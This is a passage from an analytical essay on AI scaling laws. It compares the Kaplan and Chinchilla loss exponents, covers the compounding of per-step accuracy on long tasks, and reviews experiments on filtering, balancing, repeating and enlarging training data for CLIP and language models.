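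Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, sets out the necessary algebra. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so a fixed budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*. The best way to divide the budget keeps the two reducible terms in a constant ratio. *N* then grows as *C*^(*b*/(*a*+*b*)) and *D* as *C*^(*a*/(*a*+*b*)), and the loss becomes

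*L* = *E* + *K* *C*^−κ, with κ = *ab*/(*a* + *b*),

where *K* is another constant. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, κ is 0.154, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91, times the compute. The developer would spend it on a network about 8 times as large and about 12 times as much data.

| Fit | What is halved | Compute exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
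| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.154 | about 91 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | Reducible loss | 0.176 | about 51 times |

Most of the gap between a million and 91 comes from the floor, the irreducible loss *E*, rather than from a disagreement about the facts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published exponents and found that nearly all studies get about 0.05 if they fit a power law without an irreducible term. We can see why from the Chinchilla formula, in which the slope of *total* loss on logarithmic axes is κ(*L* − *E*)/*L*. At a loss of 2.5 this is 0.05, the same as Kaplan's exponent, and at Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 it is only 0.02. Ord noticed that Chinchilla's curve bends in this way and concluded that Chinchilla makes things worse. He is right about total loss, but a floor would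 produce the same bend. If the floor is real, no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.94, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord said that it takes a million times as much compute to halve the error "that's remaining". If he meant the error that a better model could still remove, the Chinchilla figure applies.

Each number also has its own weakness. In the graph that Ord uses, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop-days, which is only about 10^19 FLOP at the upper end. By his figures, GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as that. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes between roughly 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP but diverge strongly on either side, so most of Ord's example lies where they disagree.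 The figure of 91 depends on the developer dividing the compute optimally, on the formula holding far outside the range of the experiments, and on *E* being correct. The value of *E* matters a great deal, because if the true floor were 1.79 instead of 1.69, the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.15, not 0.25.

I think the reducible loss is the better measure of what scaling can still achieve, since the rest of the loss comes from unpredictability in the data and not from a flaw in the model. But 91 times the compute is still a large increase. Ord points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. On Kaplan's curve, a 70-fold increase lowers the total loss by 19%. On the Chinchilla curve, it removes 48% of the reducible loss if the developer trains both models optimally. Returns diminish on either curve, and a user cannot infer from either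 percentage how much better the new model will be.

### Choosing the vertical axis

Whether the returns look good or bad depends on what we plot. In the long-tail model with *s* = 0.4, ten times as much data reduces the remaining error by 48%. The number of items the model has learned is proportional to *D*^(1/(1+*s*)), so it grows 5.2-fold. The two figures differ because the new items are rare and contribute little to the average error. A specialist may find the model useful for the first time because of these items, even though someone who needs only common knowledge will hardly notice them.

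Accuracy, loss and economic value have no common unit, so converting one into another requires an extra assumption. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* describes one attempt, in which a judge reads text and must decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. Under certain assumptions, halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs. The judge's time is a more intuitive measure than loss, but it reflects how closely the text resembles human writing rather than how useful it is.

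Ord accepts that financial returns could rise quickly with technical quality, even if quality rises slowly with compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West suggested that exponentially growing costs may be acceptable if the value grows exponentially too. He cited two graphs from OpenAI in which compute and revenue both roughly triple every year.

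Ord replied that if compute caused the revenue, revenue would have to be almost exactly proportional to compute. He found this implausible, because revenue also depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. His objection is persuasive about the two graphs, since we can infer little about which quantity drives the other from the fact that they triple together. But it only removes one piece of evidence that value scales well, and no measurement in the thread shows that value scales badly.

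The choice of measure also affects whether progress looks smooth or sudden. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is that probability to the tenth power. The middle column below shows this score.

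| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting ten in a row right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

A model whose per-token accuracy improves steadily from 50% to 80% seems to make almost no progress on this test, and then its score rises sharply as accuracy goes from 80% to 99%. If the test gave partial credit for each correct token, the jump would disappear. The better scoring method depends on the use. All-or-nothing scoring suits phone numbers, because one wrong digit makes a number useless, while partial credit suits translation, where one clumsy word is fine.

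Scoring does not explain every jump, though. Michaud and colleagues saw sudden drops in loss on individual tasks, even though loss falls with every small increase in the probability of the right answer. They also tracked the loss on individual tokens in real language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens it dropped abruptly at a particular model size. More often it improved at several sizes, which they interpret as most predictions drawing on many quanta at once. Real abilities can therefore appear suddenly even if the average loss never drops suddenly.

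### Small gains that compound

The last column of the table is the basis of another reply to the pessimists. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p*^*t*. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

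*H* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), or roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1.

When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, *H* rises from 69 steps to 693. A test made of single steps would show an improvement of 0.9 percentage points, although the model can now do tasks ten times as long. For *H* to double at regular intervals, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so the gains in accuracy keep shrinking even though the length of the tasks grows exponentially.

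This shows that progress on long tasks can be fast even as the accuracy curve flattens, but compute is still no more productive than the loss curve implies. *H* is inversely proportional to the error rate, so if the error rate fell in proportion to Chinchilla's reducible loss, doubling *H* would still take about 91 times the compute. Unlike accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, *H* has no upper limit.

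One objection is that real errors are not independent. A model that has misunderstood a task will probably keep making mistakes, but one that checks its work may recover. Sinha and colleagues state that they assume a constant error rate and no self-correction, and then test how models actually behave.

Their test is deliberately simple. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failures should be errors in carrying out the steps. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and made them answer without writing out any reasoning.

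All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted for considerably more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, though no family had more than four sizes to compare.

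Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the conversation alone explained this, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when more of the previous answers were wrong. The models were apparently continuing the pattern of their own mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The objection is therefore justified for these models, and the simple formula overstates how far they get through a task.

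Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, models had to add as many numbers as possible in one turn while staying at least 80% accurate. Without reasoning, large models managed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. So changing how a model is trained and run can remove a failure that persists when the network is made larger.

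Adding numbers is not much like ordinary work, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones. Evidence from more realistic tasks suggests a departure from the formula in the opposite direction. Ord had proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need for the task, but in the discussion with Tremlett he now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the rate falls as tasks get longer. This could be because agents recover from errors, or because they fail early on the tasks that don't suit them, leaving mostly manageable ones. Hamilton's estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20 from those of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The compounding argument is sound as a warning about short tests, but it can't be used to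 forecast reliably how long a task a model will manage.

### Steady progress and unknown abilities

A logarithmic curve still gives steady yearly gains while the inputs grow exponentially. On the Chinchilla curve, exponential growth in compute also gives steady progress, shrinking the reducible loss by a constant percentage each year. Ord cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together, these increase effective compute 12-fold a year. At that rate, the 91-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss takes 1.8 years, compared with 3.3 years from the fourfold growth in training compute alone.

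The loss can keep falling even if developers don't spend more each year. Lu considers the case where the yearly budget of physical resources stays the same but the efficiency of hardware and software keeps doubling. If it doubles every two years, the formula with κ = 0.154 gives a reducible loss of about 50% of its starting value after ten years and 29% after twenty. Without any gains in efficiency, progress nearly stops, with the reducible loss at 69% after ten years and 63% after twenty.

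Ord does not dispute that progress over time has been impressive. He objects that it has depended on exponentially growing inputs, which cannot continue forever, and that better algorithms reduce the inputs needed without making the curve less steep. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, but we can't tell from the curves alone when the growth in inputs will end.

The curves are even less informative about which abilities a model will have at a given loss. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare but important ability can have almost no effect on it. If one token in 10,000 depends on careful reasoning, and a model that learns to reason reduces its loss on those tokens from 3 to 1, its average loss falls by 0.0002, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could reduce the loss by the same amount.

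Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, falls roughly in line with its loss on the kind it was trained on, but stays higher by a constant amount. This is some evidence that the gains are broad. But the finding concerns average loss on text that people had already written, and it doesn't show whether a model could solve an unfamiliar problem.

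The two simplest demonstrations of the long-tail law show the limitation clearly. Hutter's program only looks up stored answers, so it fails on every item that is not in its data. The networks trained by Michaud and colleagues learned rules that also work on new strings of bits. Yet both follow a power law as the data grow, with the same exponent when the long tail is the same.

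## Experiments that change the training data

In the long-tail explanation of scaling, the exponent depends on how rare the rare items are, so changing the mixture of training data might change the curve. Researchers have tested this by training new models on data they filtered, rebalanced, enlarged or repeated. Their results bear on whether the need for exponentially more examples comes from learning itself or from training on unselected web data.

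### Shifting a curve and changing its slope

Suppose that a model's error is *E* + *A*/*D*^α, where *D* is the amount of data. A better dataset may shift this curve by lowering *A* without changing α. If *A* falls from *A*₀ to *A*₁, the data needed to reach a given error falls by a factor of (*A*₀/*A*₁)^(1/α), whatever that error is. If α is 0.25, halving *A* cuts the data needed by a factor of 16. But each further halving of the reducible error, *A*/*D*^α, still takes 16 times as much data.

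A higher α changes the slope, so the saving in data grows with the dataset. If α rose from 0.25 to 0.5, each halving of the reducible error would take 4 times as much data instead of 16 times. In a log-linear trend, *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*, a shift raises *a* and a change of slope raises *b*.

Any number of past shifts is consistent with diminishing returns, because each one works only once. Developers can still make steady progress on an unchanged slope, as long as they find a new shift every year.

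### Better pairs at equal compute

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a competition in which the network, the training code and the compute stay fixed and participants change only the data. In the main track, they select from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of one network, ViT-L/14, after training on each of four datasets with the same compute. Each training run used about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats.

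| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's data for CLIP | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

LAION-2B has almost six times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it raises accuracy by only 0.3 points. Training on DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B, raises accuracy by another 6.1 points. Gadre and colleagues built DataComp-1B by combining two simple filters. A larger network trained on LAION-2B with nine times the compute still scored lower, at 78.5%. Switching to DataComp-1B also produced the large gain on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!".

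Unlike filtering, which removes poor examples, balancing removes surplus examples of common things. Xu, Xie and colleagues balanced web data for CLIP in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) and called the result MetaCLIP. As *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) explains, they matched captions to a list of keywords and resampled the pairs to make the keywords more evenly distributed. *MicroCLIP* (2026), a model for microscope images, uses a version of this rule. If a category has *n* examples, each one stays with probability min(1, *t*/*n*), where the threshold *t* is 5,000. A category with 50,000 images keeps about a tenth of them, and one with 2,000 keeps them all.

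*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) says MetaCLIP's method improves significantly on CLIP, but criticizes it for balancing only the captions, which may not match the pictures. The paper's own method also groups the pictures into clusters and samples from those.

Balancing lets a developer search a larger pool for pictures of a rare bird without training on everything else in the pool, but it cannot create new pictures. One can quantify this benefit with the long-tail model, in which item *k* has a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+*s*) and takes τ examples to learn.

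1. A pool of *P* pairs contains at least τ examples of about *n* items, where *n* is proportional to *P*^(1/(1+*s*)).
2. If the developer keeps at most τ examples of each item, the training set has *D* = *n*τ(1 + 1/*s*) pairs, so *D* is proportional to *n*.
3. The error on everything rarer is proportional to *n*^−*s*, and therefore to *D*^−*s*.

Without balancing, the error is proportional to *D*^(−*s*/(1+*s*)). If *s* is 0.4, balancing raises the exponent from 0.29 to 0.4, and halving the error takes about 6 times as many training pairs instead of 11. This changes the slope only for the pairs on which the network trains. The pool of raw data must still grow 11-fold, so balancing in this model saves only compute. Balancing also assumes that the developer can recognise every item in advance.

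### Could selection beat the power law?

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that selecting training examples can do better still. It starts from the observation that when a power law has a small exponent, most additional examples teach the model very little, so much of the data is redundant.

The reason can be seen in a guessing game where a learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1 from example numbers, each labelled as above or below it. An example helps only if it falls inside the range where the cut-off could still be. After *n* random examples, that range is about 2/*n* wide, so narrowing it to a thousandth takes about 2,000 examples. A learner who can pick the middle of the range each time needs only ten. The error therefore falls as a power law with random examples but exponentially with well-chosen ones.

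Sorscher and colleagues proved a similar result for the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates its inputs with a flat boundary. Its error on random data falls as 1/*D*. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, which lie closest to the boundary, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number kept. But the share kept has to shrink as the pool grows. If the share stays fixed, the error falls quickly for a while and then falls as 1/*D* again.

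The developer also needs a very good way of ranking examples. In the theory, a rough first classifier ranks them, and the ranking gets worse as the angle between the classifier's boundary and the true one grows. With an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the pool eventually gains nothing. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%, and beyond either limit the power law returns. In small pools, keeping the hardest examples hurts performance, because the model has not yet learned the basics.

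Experiments with image networks on three datasets, including ImageNet, confirmed the main predictions, and the error fell faster than a power law over part of the range. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet. Most scaled poorly, and even the best let them discard only about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy. They suggested that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because people had already curated it, and they expected larger gains from web data.

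The exponential improvement probably does not carry over to web data. Gadre and colleagues note that the 2022 experiments did not include image-text training or datasets larger than ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. DataComp-1B keeps only about 11% of its pool and works well, but this is a large gain at one budget, and measuring the rate of improvement requires more than one. The guessing game also has the same limitation as the long-tail model. Ten perfectly placed numbers are enough, but finding them in a random collection requires first collecting about 2,000.

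### Good data wears out

A stricter filter leaves fewer pairs, so a long training run repeats each of them more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) examined this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using a pool of 128 million pairs and a small CLIP network. One filter, modelled on LAION's, kept the best 10%. When the network was trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5 points compared with no filtering. After about 450 million, when each filtered pair had been used more than 30 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

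Goyal and colleagues model this with an exponent that weakens on each pass through the data. If the exponent is *b* on the first pass, it is *b*(½)^(*k*/τ) after *k* passes, where τ is here a half-life. After four passes, the top 10% of pairs was less useful than fresh pairs ranked between 30% and 40% from the top. In their ImageNet curves, keeping the top 10% works best for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They warn that these thresholds may be higher for larger pools, because CLIP learns by comparing pairs, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

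The fits by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that data quality affects the slope. The exponent is 0.18 for the best tenth of the data and 0.10 for the worst of the four groups they compared. With unlimited fresh data, halving the reducible error would take about 47 times as much of the best data or about 1,000 times as much of the worst. However, they gave every group the same *A*, which they regard as a property of the test. Their formula therefore attributes most differences in quality to the exponent, even if better data really just shifts the curve. Each group also contained only 12.8 million pairs, too few to show what happens over many tenfold increases.

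### Why CLIP copes better with rare categories

The training method, as well as the data, affects how badly a model does on rare things. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary supervised classifiers, which learn from pictures with category labels. CLIP's accuracy on a category depends less on how common the category is in the training data, and this dependence weakens as the training set grows.

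To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same pictures with the same type of image network. One important difference is the set of options a model chooses from during training. A supervised classifier for ImageNet always chooses among all 1,000 categories, so common categories keep competing with rare ones. CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch, which covered about 600 categories in a batch of 1,024 pairs from their data. When they gave the supervised classifier a random subset of the categories at each step, its bias towards common categories fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on equally simple captions. A subset of around 100 categories worked best.

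CLIP was also more accurate and less dependent on frequency when it trained on titles, descriptions and tags together than when the text contained little beyond the category name. It benefited from pictures of things outside the 1,000 categories, which a supervised classifier cannot use without new labels. But the uneven mixture of web data made the bias worse. When the researchers cut some categories to a single example in a dataset of about 450,000 pictures, CLIP trained from scratch also failed on those categories. It did much better with a text network that had already trained on a larger dataset.

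These findings are compatible with the log-linear trend, because Wen and colleagues looked at individual categories, while Udandarao and colleagues averaged over groups of concepts. When Wen and colleagues averaged too, rare categories still did worse, but accuracy varied widely among them. In YFCC-15M, they found 29 ImageNet categories that each appeared in fewer than ten captions. A CLIP model trained on this dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. Among categories with one caption, it scored 72% on the potter's wheel and 6% on the curly-coated retriever. The retriever may be harder to identify because ImageNet has many other dogs, while few other categories look like a potter's wheel. The dataset may also contain pictures of these categories whose captions don't name them.

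A different training task on the same pictures makes a model less sensitive to frequency, so *b* is not fixed. However, Wen and colleagues point out that CLIP still needs far more data than a supervised classifier with clean labels to reach the same accuracy on a fixed list of categories.

### One hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of collecting more data instead of selecting it. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as the largest dataset previously reported. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They then trained models similar to CLIP on the full dataset and on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Each model's training covered 100 billion pairs in total,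 counting repeats, so it used each pair in the smallest subset 100 times and each pair in the full dataset once. The comparison therefore isolates the value of new pairs over repeated ones.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest network, in per cent.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
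| Bird species, from ten examples each | 58.4 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Dollar Street, place of origin | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE, country of origin | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |

The last tenfold increase in data made no significant difference across the standard Western-centred tests (*p* = 0.9), but it did on the tests of cultural diversity (*p* = 0.002). In one of these, Dollar Street, the model has to work out where photographs of household items from around the world come from. Its accuracy rises by 5.5 points with the first tenfold increase and 5.4 with the second, which is almost exactly log-linear. ImageNet accuracy rises by 4.0 points and then by 0.7. The bird test counts as Western-centred, but accuracy on it also keeps rising steadily, probably because many species are rare in the data.

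Languages show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues tested whether the models could match pictures with captions in 36 languages. The increase from 10 to 100 billion pairs helped languages that are rare online, such as Telugu (0.036% of the data), more than common ones, and this difference was greater in larger networks.

Whether more data still helps at this scale thus depends on the test. Scores on common objects stop improving once the model has seen plenty of them, but scores on rarer things can still rise because the model has hardly seen them. Wang and colleagues checked whether ImageNet scores level off merely because they are already high. Across languages, they found only a weak correlation between a model's score and its later gain.

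Their results also show a drawback of filtering. They used a CLIP model to select 5 billion well-matched English image-text pairs. A network trained on these pairs did well on Western-centred tests but did worse on tests of cultural diversity than one trained on the same amount of unfiltered English data. When a filter appears to reduce the data needed to do well on ImageNet, it may only have made the training set more like ImageNet.

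In a gentler experiment, Wang and colleagues rebalanced the data. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8% of it, and they raised each to 1%. Māori started at 0.001%, so the available Māori pairs appeared about 1,000 times as often in training. Performance improved considerably on the rare languages and fell slightly on common ones. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of a larger dataset by reweighting existing data.

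### Getting more from the same text

Repetition matters for language models because spending on pretraining compute has grown much faster than the supply of web text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated data and found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of the result, repeating text beyond four passes brings negligible gains compared with training on new text. Adding computer code to the text also let developers scale up by another factor of two.

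Four passes is not a fixed limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a language model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They started with 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards. With the usual recipe, adding passes or enlarging the network eventually raised the loss, because the models fitted accidental details of the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does not include such a rise, and they fitted it without most of the runs that showed one.

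Kim and colleagues fixed the problem with two old techniques. The first, weight decay, pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, which makes it less likely to memorise details. The best setting was up to about 30 times the usual one, and the loss then fell steadily as the network grew. The second, an ensemble, combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. The loss reached 3.75 with the usual recipe. Extrapolation to unlimited size suggests it would reach 3.43 with strong weight decay and 3.17 with both techniques.

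They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last figure. That estimate extrapolates to infinitely many infinitely large networks, but an ensemble of five real networks with 1.4 billion parameters each already reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. Users also don't have to run the whole ensemble. A single network with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of that size.

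Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each of the three recipes. The curves had similar floors and exponents between 0.23 and 0.24, so the better recipes shifted the curve by a roughly constant factor but barely changed its slope. The fits are rough because they rely on only four dataset sizes and several layers of extrapolation, and the researchers call this part of their analysis preliminary. Still, the result is evidence that careless training does not explain the slope.

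They report a larger saving in data for a model that had already completed pretraining. An ensemble of eight models, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. Training on the full 73 billion tokens with standard settings gave 39.2%, so they count the result as a 17.5-fold saving. However, part of the difference comes from poor standard settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the run on 73 billion tokens did not use them.

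### Data against models

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from better data with those from better networks and training methods between 2019 and 2025. For each year, Patel and Han took a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

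They then trained models with an old recipe on new text and with a new recipe on old text. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten mostly multiple-choice tests, because loss depends on the kind of text in each collection and would not have been a fair measure. At a training budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a developer using the 2019 text would need about 12 times the compute to get the same score. Better models made training 3.7 times as efficient.

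The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent. A model that adds a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the text accounts for 88% of the variance in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold per year. Much of the inefficiency of training in 2019 therefore came from the text rather than from anything inherent in learning. However, this saving was measured at only one budget, so the improvements could just shift the scaling curve without changing its slope.

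The experiments also used a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training compute. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, because these can also learn from mediocre text and would have to repeat a small, select collection many times. Experiments on small models may also underestimate the value of better recipes. Many improvements of these years, such as methods that keep training stable, were useful mainly because they made much larger runs possible, and a run of 10^19 FLOP hardly needs them.

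Another limitation is that Patel and Han chose relatively easy tests, because small models would fail harder ones. Text filtered for its effect on model performance may suit such tests particularly well. A twelvefold saving on multiple-choice questions need not mean a twelvefold saving on long proofs or programming projects. Patel and Han also left out synthetic text, which laboratories use widely. They warn that if synthetic text adds little, the main source of pretraining gains will stall, because selecting from a fixed body of text can improve it only so far.

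## Tests on unfamiliar styles and combinations

The last step of the forum's inference concerns material that a model has not seen. A picture can be unfamiliar because it shows a rare concept, such as a wormsnake, or because it shows a common concept in an unseen style, such as a charcoal sketch of a dog when the model was trained only on photographs. It can also combine common concepts that never appeared together in training, such as a melted apple.

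The link between frequency and accuracy applies directly only to rare concepts. In a dataset with a million pictures of dogs, "dog" has a frequency of one million, even if none of the pictures are drawings. Similarly, we cannot tell from the separate counts for "apple" and "melted" how often the two occur together. We can therefore use the log-linear trend to predict low accuracy on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!", but to predict accuracy on the sketch or the melted apple, we also need an assumption about how models reuse what they have learned.

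### Drawings of familiar objects

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and classifiers trained on it do badly on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the same categories. CLIP does far better. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the sketches too, so a fair measure of CLIP's advantage must account for accuracy on ImageNet. Researchers plot the two accuracies for many ImageNet-trained models and use the trend to predict a model's accuracy on the sketches, β(*x*), from its accuracy on ImageNet, *x*. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the sketches minus β(*x*).

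In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues traced CLIP's effective robustness to the diversity of its training pictures. They paired 463,622 ImageNet pictures with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these pairs was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures, so learning from text does not explain CLIP's robustness advantage. They also trained a network on the pictures in YFCC-15M without captions, then used a simple word search to attach category names to about a ninth of the pictures. This network was almost as robust as a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

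Fang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which training on a smaller random sample of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More data of the same kind therefore moves a model along the usual trend, while a different mixture of pictures can move it above that trend.

Diverse web data could help in two ways. Varied photographs might teach a network the general shapes of things, or the web might contain many sketches like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using a CLIP image network to measure how similar pictures were. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy there.

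The researchers then retrained CLIP without the close matches. For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model that matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet would get about 14% on the sketches, so the close matches account for about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

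However, many other drawings remained in the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that a model could still have combined what it learned from sketches of cats with what it learned from photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues instead removed the whole style from the data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024).

They began by labelling 19,000 random web pictures by hand. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine textures, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They then used classifiers trained on these labels to sort LAION-200M, and kept only the pictures classified with high confidence, which came to 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the standard tests, many of which mixed the two kinds. The table shows the average accuracy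 of the same CLIP network, in per cent, after training on each of three sets of 57 million pairs.

| Training data | Tests with natural pictures | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural pictures, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

A model trained without renditions recognises fewer than half as many of them as a model trained with them. An estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample are renditions, which was enough for a model trained on it to score almost as well as one trained on the set with 13 million. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pairs. At every size, the model without renditions got about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests, so fourteen times as many photographs did not narrow the gap. The classifiers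 made mistakes, so perhaps a million of the "natural" pictures were something else, and a model trained on no drawings at all might do even worse.

The two studies are compatible. After the researchers removed close matches to six tests at once from the 2023 training set, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were still renditions. Models trained on it had therefore seen millions of drawings, probably including drawings of some of the objects in the tests. CLIP can recognise a new drawing without having seen a close match, but it does much worse if it has hardly seen any drawings.

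For styles missing from the training data, this supports the forum's view that scaling does not help a model generalize far beyond its data. This matters less in practice, because web data cover most styles and developers can add pictures in a missing style. Some learning also transfers between styles. Models trained on more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

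### Objects that never appeared together

A model that has seen dogs only in photographs and sketches only of cats has to combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, studied combinations of objects. They searched each CLIP model's training data for the objects that appear in two standard tests of matching pictures with captions, using the same tools as Udandarao and colleagues. They then selected the test examples whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all in the same training example. When the task was to find the picture for a caption, 17% to 44% of the examples qualified, depending on the training data.

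The models did about as well on these examples as on those with familiar combinations. Their success depended on how often the separate objects had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues predicted this success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, √(*f*₁*f*₂) for two objects. They reasoned that if a model recognises each object independently, its chance of getting both right is the product of the two chances, so a low chance for either object makes success on both unlikely.

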